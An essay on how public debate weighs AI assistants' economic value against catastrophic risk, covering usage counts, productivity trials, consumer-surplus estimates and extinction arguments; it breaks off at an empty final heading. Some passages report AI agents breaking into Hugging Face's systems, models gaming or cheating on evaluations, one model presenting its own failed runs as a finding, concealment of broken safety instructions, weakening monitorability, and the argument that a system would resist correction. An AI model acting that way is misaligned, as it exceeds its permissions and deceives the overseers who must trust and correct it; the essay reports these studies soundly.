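# The economic value of AI assistants and the risk of catastrophe: how public debate weighs them

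## The dispute and its terms

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose AI systems that more than a billion people use for writing, search, coding and other tasks. Some of the people who build them say that later systems could kill everyone. In September 2026 the US news site Axios wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. To illustrate the first group, Axios sketched a mid-career manager with little time to experiment, who uses a model to look things up and write better emails, and does not understand the hype. For the second, it sketched a data scientist at Anthropic, which makes Claude, who watches new models beat expectations all day and spends the evenings discussing whether they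 will cure cancer or go rogue. Axios gave no survey figures for either group, so the contrast is a journalist's summary of the mood that month.

Many people discount the data scientist's fears because of the manager's experience. They reason that if the product is helpful and mostly well behaved, warnings of catastrophe deserve little weight. Others reply that a tool's usefulness this year is little evidence of what a far more capable system would do.

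### What AI assistants do, and for how many people

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The model behind an assistant can summarise a contract, write software, produce a picture and operate a computer, whereas a chess program can only play chess.

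OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) announced that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by August 2026. These are the companies' own counts, and they cannot be added together because one is weekly, the other is monthly, and many people use both products. Most users do not pay. Earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI counted a little over 50 million subscribers, about one in eighteen.

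Much of the use of AI assistants is ordinary. Google reports that 63 per cent of Gemini's users talk to it aloud, that students upload their schoolwork, and that the app generates more than 150 million images a day. The newest products act as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working while the user is away. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), gave the example of a manager who learns in the evening that a competitor has launched a rival product, telephones the agent, and finds a revised launch plan ready the next morning.

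Few people have used AI systems that act on their own. OpenAI's agent products for office work and coding had about 35 million weekly users in September 2026, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). That is roughly 3 per cent of the company's audience. This partly explains the split that Axios described, because the warnings mostly concern such agents, while the typical user has used a system that answers questions.

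### What the warnings are about

A catastrophic risk, in the sense most relevant here, is a chance of very many deaths or of lasting damage to society. In an assessment for the US government by the research organisation RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use "global catastrophic risk" for incidents that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at a global scale. In a 2022 statute that Pielke quotes in *Global Existential Risks*, the US Congress defined the narrower term "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Writers on AI commonly widen that term to include outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its ability to shape its own future.

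California lawmakers set a far lower threshold. Their 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, treats a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of property damage, according to the California Assembly analysis of the bill. Extinction would kill more than a hundred million times that many people. Someone who calls catastrophic risk from AI well supported and someone who calls it science fiction may not disagree, because the first may mean a large cyberattack and the second extinction.

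The scenario at the centre of the extinction debate is called "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines the term more loosely, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A brief episode that ends well could meet the panel's definition but not the stricter one. The panel was writing about such an episode, in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined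 to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The basic case for concern starts from developers' efforts to build systems more capable than people at most intellectual work. Developers train a network on examples, adjusting the strength of its internal connections until the outputs improve, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. Bengio and colleagues note that the inner workings of the resulting systems remain poorly understood. Alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, is therefore imperfect. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Overseers can notice and correct such faults while a system is less capable than they are, but a system that understood its safeguards better than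 their designers did might plan around them. Competition makes these problems harder to address, because a developer that stops to investigate may fall behind one that does not. Each step in this argument is open to challenge, and the conclusion that extinction is a real possibility requires all of them to hold.

### Two documents from 2023

These worries are decades old, but the current public argument dates from two short texts that appeared a week apart. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the signatories, who included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two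 of the world's most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta signed. The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign it. The signatures are good evidence that many experts took the danger seriously, but they give little indication of how large those experts thought it was.

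Marc Andreessen replied on 6 June with *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay of nearly 7,000 words. He is a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He argued that intelligence improves almost every outcome in life, from health to income to the settling of conflicts, and that AI will add to human intelligence, so almost everything people care about can get better. He imagined an "infinitely patient" assistant for every person and a tutor for every child, and he called the spread of AI a moral obligation. He attributed the fear of AI to a moral panic of the kind that, he said, had greeted every important technology from electric lighting to the internet, but he conceded that a panic can still involve a real concern.

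Andreessen answered the extinction warning with a separate argument. He wrote that AI is code that people build, own and control, that it is not alive and has no goals, and that the idea that it will decide to kill humanity is therefore a "category error". The benefits he listed earlier in the essay do not support this claim about what AI is. The case for concern rests on a system working effectively towards an outcome nobody intended, which does not require the system to be alive. The UN panel's findings on agents make his confidence in ruling that out harder to justify. His further complaint, that those who warn of extinction offer no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when danger is near, is harder to answer.

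### The main positions

Andreessen is the best-known member of a group who think AI's benefits show that fears about it are misplaced, or at least make them look perverse. Its members differ in how sure they are. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that AI would, on balance, contribute massively to society through better healthcare, safer cars and cheaper goods, and that he could not see how it would lead to extinction. But he took bias and job losses seriously and, out of respect for Hinton and Bengio, promised to ask people who believed in the extinction risk to explain it. The most extreme members are the "effective accelerationists", who want AI built as fast as possible. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies these communities, told TechTarget for *Beyond AI doomerism* that they would consider even the end of humanity good if intelligence went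 on to spread through the universe. People who hold that view accept that AI may be deadly, so their support for it does not depend on it being safe or helpful to anyone now living.

People on the other side think either that the danger outweighs the benefits or that the benefits depend on managing it. Those two views lead to different policies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost any intellectual task. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but they hold that societies must manage the risks effectively to realise AI's full potential, since misuse and malfunction erode trust and slow adoption. Opponents often call everyone in this group "doomers" and portray them as hostile to technology. But in his fieldwork among AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Kaplan found broad agreement that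 AI holds great promise as well as great peril, and he had never heard any of them call themselves "doomers".

A third group thinks that both camps neglect harms that AI already causes. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ng quotes, lists discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft and labour exploitation, and calls talk of doom a huge distraction from them. The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is the distraction hypothesis. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains how this could happen. Legislatures pass a limited number of laws, researchers have limited time, and rules written against a future superintelligence can work against other aims. For instance, limits on the open release of models might slow a rogue system but also protect monopolies. The four think extinction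 is very unlikely but not impossible, and they want some research on it to continue. One reason they think it unlikely is that a hostile AI would first need a fully automated economy to keep itself running, which would give people plenty of warning. One of the four is a vice president at Google, so the position is not held only by critics of the industry.

Some who share this view also doubted that AI would improve much further. Jesse McCrosky, then a researcher at Mozilla, told TechTarget that generative AI had reached a plateau, but models have since improved. His mistake does not undermine the argument about attention, which concerns how people respond to warnings rather than how good the models are. This group gets no more support from Andreessen than from the safety researchers. In the text on his firm's site, a16z, he treats worries about hate speech and misinformation as the work of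 "thought police".

The developers themselves say that AI offers great benefit and poses great danger. OpenAI hopes for "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery", and its chief executive signed the extinction statement. The two beliefs are compatible, but outsiders ask why the developers are racing to build the technology if the danger is real. Axios observed that critics suspect them of either hypocrisy or using fear as marketing. This suspicion grew in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios also pointed out that the laboratories work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them. Their staff may therefore know things that the public does not, and the public has little means of checking what they say.

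### Three questions in one argument

People on all sides tend to treat three questions as one: whether AI is useful, whether it is dangerous, and whether its usefulness tells us anything about its danger. The first concerns existing systems, and economists can try to measure the answer. The second, at least for extinction, concerns systems that nobody has yet built, so the evidence has to be indirect. The argument from usefulness holds that warnings of catastrophe can be set aside because today's AI is helpful and mostly well behaved, which depends on answering yes to the third question.

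The usefulness of AI systems might bear on their danger in several ways, some reassuring and others worrying. Good behaviour across billions of conversations is some evidence about the systems that produced it, and possibly about their successors. But the abilities that make a system helpful can also make it harmful. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that write working software and also help to create malware. Other people doubt the danger because assistants disappoint them. An assistant that fumbles a simple request does not look like a threat to civilisation, so the manager in the Axios sketch may dismiss the warnings for that reason, while an enthusiast may dismiss them because AI seems so good.

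People can also treat usefulness as a benefit to weigh against the risk. Suppose one person thinks a cure for cancer would be worth a one per cent chance of disaster, and another thinks the helpfulness of ChatGPT shows there is no such chance. Both may vote against the same regulation, but the first accepts that the danger is real and chooses to run the risk, and would have to change their mind if the chance turned out to be ten per cent.

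## How much AI assistants are worth, and how that is measured

Economists measure the benefits of AI in four main ways. They add up what AI companies earn, test how much more work people do with AI than without it, estimate how much users would have to be paid to give it up, or look for its effects in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year. These methods give very different results. For the United States in 2024, one estimate of the value to users was about fourteen times the companies' revenue. Economists still struggle to find AI's effect on productivity in the national statistics.

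### What companies earn

Revenue is the simplest measure, because it is the money customers have paid. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put the US revenue of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google from generative AI at roughly $7 billion in 2024, in a newspaper article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Generative AI includes AI assistants and other systems that produce text, images or other content. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025, not counting sales to businesses.

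Revenue is a poor measure of benefit when most users pay nothing. A student who uses the free version of ChatGPT to get through a calculus course adds nothing to subscription revenue, however much she learns. Revenue can also exceed the benefit when an employer buys subscriptions for staff who get little out of them.

Investment is far larger than these revenues. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, about four times the $97 billion they spent in 2020. Projected spending for 2026 exceeds $800 billion, more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Some of that money pays for things other than AI assistants. The rest is a bet on future income, so it is evidence of what the companies expect to earn, not of what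 anyone has gained so far.

### Whether AI speeds up work

Economists can measure the benefit at work more directly by comparing people who have AI with people who do not. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. It gave agents the tool in stages, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The model was trained on earlier conversations, including those of the best agents, so its suggestions could help newcomers use their methods.

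METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, got a very different result with experienced programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

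This was a hard test for the models, because people who have maintained a program for years know things about it that a model has to work out from the code. The models of early 2025 are also well out of date now. We can therefore infer little from the slowdown about programmers today. The developers' misjudgment of AI's effect on their work is harder to dismiss, because many other estimates of AI's benefits rely on people's own reports of how much it helps them.

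METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the raw results the following February (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range of uncertainty from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

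By then the trial's design had begun to fail, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants told METR that they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. The trial was missing the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the trial's estimate. That is plausible, although the 2025 trial had shown that developers' expectations can be badly wrong.

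Surveys give much higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can overstate value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour rather than a week, but the speedup adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

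Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

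A different method gives results that vary even more. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the person spent. The staff appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times faster. But the records covered only tasks they chose to use the agent for, so the result does not apply to their whole working week.

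People are reluctant to work without AI, so the newest randomised study gave it to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that better models help people more, at least on a task with a clear numerical score. Because no one worked without AI, the pilot does not measure the total benefit of either model.

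### What current models can finish

If an AI system could do whole jobs to a professional standard, how much it speeds up human workers would matter much less. The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

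Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had handed them in, so somebody still has to spend time finding and fixing the mistakes. A score of 65 per cent therefore does not mean that AI can take over 65 per cent of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of its test runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

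Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI's test scores rise so much faster than its economic effects. A model that does most of a task saves some labour, but it saves a lot only when nobody needs to check its work. Epoch has reached that point with one job, drawing basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right the first time. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard for employees. The two models in the title score about equally on Epoch's index of benchmarks, yet Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on this work, so benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to usefulness even when comparing the best models.

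OpenAI estimates that in October agents finished 46 per cent of the tasks its researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, put it at 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models but 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers them to users. Researchers presumably delegated tasks they thought an agent had a chance of finishing, so the rate for all of their work would probably be lower. OpenAI's staff also have more reason to make agents work well than people in most offices do.

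### What users would demand to go without

Trials at work miss what people do with assistants in their own time, such as planning a holiday or asking about a rash. Consumer surplus, which is the most that users would pay for a product minus what they actually pay, includes the value of these uses. For a product that people already have, economists can measure it as the sum users would demand to give the product up. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI in the United States in 2024 by multiplying 82.3 million adult users by the average of $98 that each would demand to go without AI for a month, and then by twelve. The result is about $97 billion a year. Revenue was $7 billion, which implies that users received about 93 per cent of the combined total.

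The $98 is an estimate from survey answers, not a price anyone paid. In their later surveys, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. They picked the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and each person answered yes or no to a single offer. Most people can say whether they would take $50 to do without ChatGPT, even though few could name its exact value to them.

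The team then fitted a curve to the answers. If S(p) is the share of users who would refuse an offer of p dollars, S falls as p rises. The median value is the offer that half of users would refuse. The mean is the area under the curve, because each user counts once for every dollar up to the sum that would win them over:

mean value = ∫ S(p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 500

The sum people demand to give up a paid assistant is already net of the subscription fee, because they would also stop paying it.

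The same team has repeated the estimate with newer surveys.

| Period | US adult users | Average demanded per month | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82.3 million | $98 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 98.8 million | $98 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115.3 million | $124.50 | $172 billion |

All of the growth between the first two rows comes from more users, as the value per user is the same in both. The most recent figure, on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest increase again came from new users.

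Users differ widely in how much they value AI. In March 2026 the mean valuation was $124.50 a month, but the median was only about $11, up from about $3 in 2025. Collis's earlier data suggest that some 44 per cent of users would have given up AI for a month for one dollar. At the other end, 12 per cent of respondents in March 2026 refused $500. If each of them is counted at $500, the most the method allows, they contribute $60 to the average of $124.50, so roughly an eighth of users account for about half of the total. Regular users value AI far more than people who rarely use it, and using it for work also raises the value. Axios described the same split between enthusiasts and everyone else.

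Such a survey can show that many people value AI substantially, that a minority value it very highly, and whether these values are rising. It cannot establish the total precisely, because respondents don't have to give anything up. People who refuse an imaginary $100 might take real money, and economists have long known that people demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. The respondents also came from Prolific, a website whose members take surveys for pay. The team set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but the sample was not drawn at random from the population, and people who join such sites may like AI more than other users do.

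Other features of the method push the estimate down. It counts only users aged 18 to 64 and ignores any value above $500. It also multiplies a monthly value by twelve, though going without AI for a year might hurt more than twelve times as much as going without it for a month. People may also forget about the AI inside search engines and other products. Since there are errors in both directions, a figure of around $100 billion or $200 billion a year is credible, but the difference between $172 billion and $183 billion is not very meaningful.

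A more basic doubt is whether the answers reflect what the tools are worth to people. The programmers in METR's first trial would presumably have demanded money to give up tools that were slowing them down. They may have valued the tools because the work felt easier, which is a real benefit, or they may simply have been mistaken. In METR's 2026 survey, the median technical worker said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. Some answers exceeded the person's entire estimated wage, and METR treated the result as weak evidence. It suggested that a future survey actually take AI away from some respondents, so that people would have a reason to answer carefully.

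Consumer surplus also covers only the people who use the product. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out effects on everyone else and possible harms to users, such as addiction and loss of skills. A person who uses AI to write thousands of fake reviews may value it highly, and the survey would count that as a gain.

### Output and jobs

GDP covers the whole economy, but it mixes the benefits of AI with the cost of building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist who has advised a US president, estimated how building data centres affected the US economy. He used a model that the Federal Reserve's staff have relied on since 1996. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

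Imports explain most of the difference. GDP counts what a country produces, so when a US company buys a foreign-made chip, the price is added as investment and subtracted as an import. About 1 of the 1.3 percentage points went on imported equipment. The rise in share prices that accompanied the construction boom also made people richer and more willing to spend, and including this extra spending doubled the effect on GDP to about 0.6 per cent. Furman cautions that this result comes from one model.

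None of that 0.6 per cent depends on AI being useful, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Furman's estimate excludes any productivity gains from using AI, and he describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large".

Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, relying mostly on evidence available by June. They found that AI had spread quickly but that most firms used it little or not at all. US productivity growth had picked up, but they attributed this mainly to causes that began before generative AI became common.

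Brynjolfsson reads the same upturn more hopefully. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported Brynjolfsson's view that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On this view, firms first spend time and money retraining staff and reorganising around a major new technology, which raises their measured output only later. Electric motors and computers both took decades to do so. If he is right, small effects are to be expected at this stage. But a technology with little to offer would also show small effects now, so the figures don't confirm the J-curve. Brynjolfsson also co-authored the customer-support study and the surplus estimates, so much of the favourable evidence comes from one economist and his collaborators.

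GDP would miss some of the benefit of AI assistants. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) summarises work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality or saves time. If a family uses a free assistant to translate a letter instead of paying a translator, GDP may fall even though the family is better off.

Studies of employment have also found small effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where AI seemed likely to matter, and matched their answers to official payroll records. Workers who used AI reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. The economists found no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Payroll records are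 much better evidence than people's impressions, but these records ended in 2024, before agents were widely used.

In a US study published in March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic ranked occupations by how much of the work people were already doing with AI. They found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations, but they did find hints that employers had slowed the hiring of young people into them. Carollo and colleagues likewise call the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed. Counts of the layoffs that companies blame on AI are weaker evidence, because a firm in trouble may cite AI to avoid admitting that its sales are falling. Some commentators have also used stable employment figures to discredit warnings of catastrophe, though those figures don't measure the risk of catastrophe.

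### Benefits received and benefits promised

AI helps with many tasks and its users value it highly, but its measured effect on the whole economy has so far been small. These findings are compatible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI supports between 1 and 7 per cent of US working hours. If it made people a quarter more productive in those hours, total output would rise by between 0.25 and 1.75 per cent over several years, which economists would find hard to separate from ordinary changes in growth. The surplus of $172 billion is large for a product that is mostly free, but it equals only about 0.5 per cent of US GDP.

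The benefits that people invoke most often in arguments about risk are much bigger, but they have not happened yet. They include cures for cancer and other major diseases, and research that runs many times faster than it does now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company already has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI believes that such a system, if developed responsibly, would lead to models that directly improve human welfare and could help to solve alignment. OpenAI has measured its progress on the intern, but the improvement in welfare is a forecast by a company that would profit from it. Neither a 15 per cent gain in customer support nor slow growth in productivity is much evidence of whether AI will cure cancer.

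The distinction matters when weighing benefits against risks because the two kinds of benefit depend on different systems. People already have the assistants that produce today's surplus, and would keep them if developers stopped building more powerful models, although they would lose later improvements. The promised cures may need the more capable systems that the warnings are about. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that the case for automating research does not settle whether to pursue rapid self-improvement by AI. Someone who opposes a halt to development because ChatGPT is useful therefore also needs to argue what the next systems would add and how likely they are to deliver it.

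## What evidence there is for catastrophic risk, and what "speculative" means

People who dismiss warnings of extinction often call them speculative. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an interview in which Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". These two criticisms are in some tension, because "very unlikely" is an estimate of a probability, while "speculative" often means that nobody can estimate it.

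"Speculative" can mean that an event has never happened, that nobody can measure its probability, that nobody has specified how it would happen, or that no observation could show the claim is wrong. Nuclear war and a large asteroid impact are useful comparisons because few people think it foolish to worry about either.

### Four meanings of "speculative"

Human extinction has never happened, so every warning of it is speculative in the sense of lacking a precedent. Some possible causes have closer precedents than others. A large asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out most species. Nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945, but no war has involved nuclear attacks by both sides. No AI system has killed people on either scale. The lack of a precedent is not enough to dismiss a danger, because the same reasoning would dismiss the danger of a nuclear war between great powers.

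Scientists can estimate the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They use data on thousands of small impacts to work out how frequency falls as size increases, then extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. With data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics, they can then estimate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to make agriculture collapse.

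The risk of nuclear war depends on what governments decide, so estimates of it rest on judgment. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces the philosopher Toby Ord's considered estimate that nuclear war has about a one in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction within a century. The figures for AI are judgments too. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that past deaths don't help in estimating the risk from AI, because AI has caused too few to reveal a trend, and any trend would describe existing technology rather than the future systems that worry people.

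The complaint that nobody has specified a causal path from AI to extinction is only partly fair. The path is clear for an asteroid, which would cause dust, darkness and famine. A nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people, but it is less clear how the last survivors would die. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main routes to extinction by AI. In one, people use AI to make weapons, such as pathogens that are deadlier and more contagious than natural ones. Researchers have already shown that a system built to design medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. As with nuclear war, it is easier to see how such weapons could cause mass death than how they could kill everyone.

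The other route is that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human survival, and people cannot stop it. Writers have described the early steps in detail but usually don't specify how the catastrophe itself would happen. In a forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor examined, participants imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cooling the planet so that its computers would run faster. Defenders of the argument reply that someone playing chess against a much stronger program can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. That is a fair point about prediction, but the expectation in chess is based on the results of many earlier games, and there is no similar record for AI catastrophe.

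It is also hard to say what would refute the warnings. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The first gives survival a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.999, so surviving the decade would favour the second view by a factor of only 1.11, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Ord's figure for nuclear war has the same problem. Andreessen's complaint that the warnings offer no testable hypothesis is largely right about their conclusion, but people can test several of their premises, such as whether training gives systems aims that nobody intended and whether overseers can detect those aims.

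### The theoretical argument

The argument about misaligned goals starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Swoboda and colleagues set out the rest of the argument. Whatever final goal a system has, it is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, acquires resources, becomes more capable and keeps its goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system that can improve itself might also become better at improving itself, and so overtake people quickly, as the mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965. When people notice that it is doing something they did not intend and try to correct it, it has a reason to resist, and by then it may be so much better at planning and persuasion that they fail.

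The argument explains coherently how a catastrophe could happen, but it doesn't give a probability. If each of its five steps had an 80 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before, the conclusion would have about a 33 per cent chance. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the conclusion would have about a 3 per cent chance. Small differences in judgment about the steps can therefore produce large differences in the result.

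Some critics doubt the first step of this argument. Today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which may make them better than older designs at working out what people mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event at which Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, put this point to Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The point weakens the comparison with Midas, but a system can understand what people want, as a con artist does, and still not pursue it.

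AI researchers are divided about the later steps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for runaway self-improvement was broadly correct. About 82 per cent thought it likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven possible traits of these systems that the median respondent rated below an even chance.

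### How models behave and how fast they improve

Laboratory tests provide more direct evidence about whether systems do things their developers did not intend. By the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since caught leading models cheating in its own evaluations. These tests show that such behaviour occurs, but they provide little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use, and cheating on a test requires far less capability than seizing control would.

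Developers commonly use one model to monitor another's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, so that they can stop it before it does harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which reports AISI's latest results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call a system monitorable to the extent that such checks can catch it misbehaving. When they tested frontier models before release, they found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In an accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), the institute stated that alignment is not solved.

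Weaker monitoring matters partly because it makes reassuring evidence less valuable, though it does not itself hurt anyone. If a model can recognise a test or hide what it is doing from a monitor, its developers can infer less from a clean record than they used to.

The warnings also depend on AI becoming far more capable, and the evidence for this is strong. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them. The two measures differ, but both suggest that agents are becoming more capable. In December 2025, AISI, which had tested more than 30 frontier systems, described the pace of development as extraordinary.

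Forecasters have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than a 2021 forecast predicted. But Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Capability is also only one condition for a catastrophe, since a very capable system that did what people wanted would not cause this kind of disaster.

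### What experts estimate

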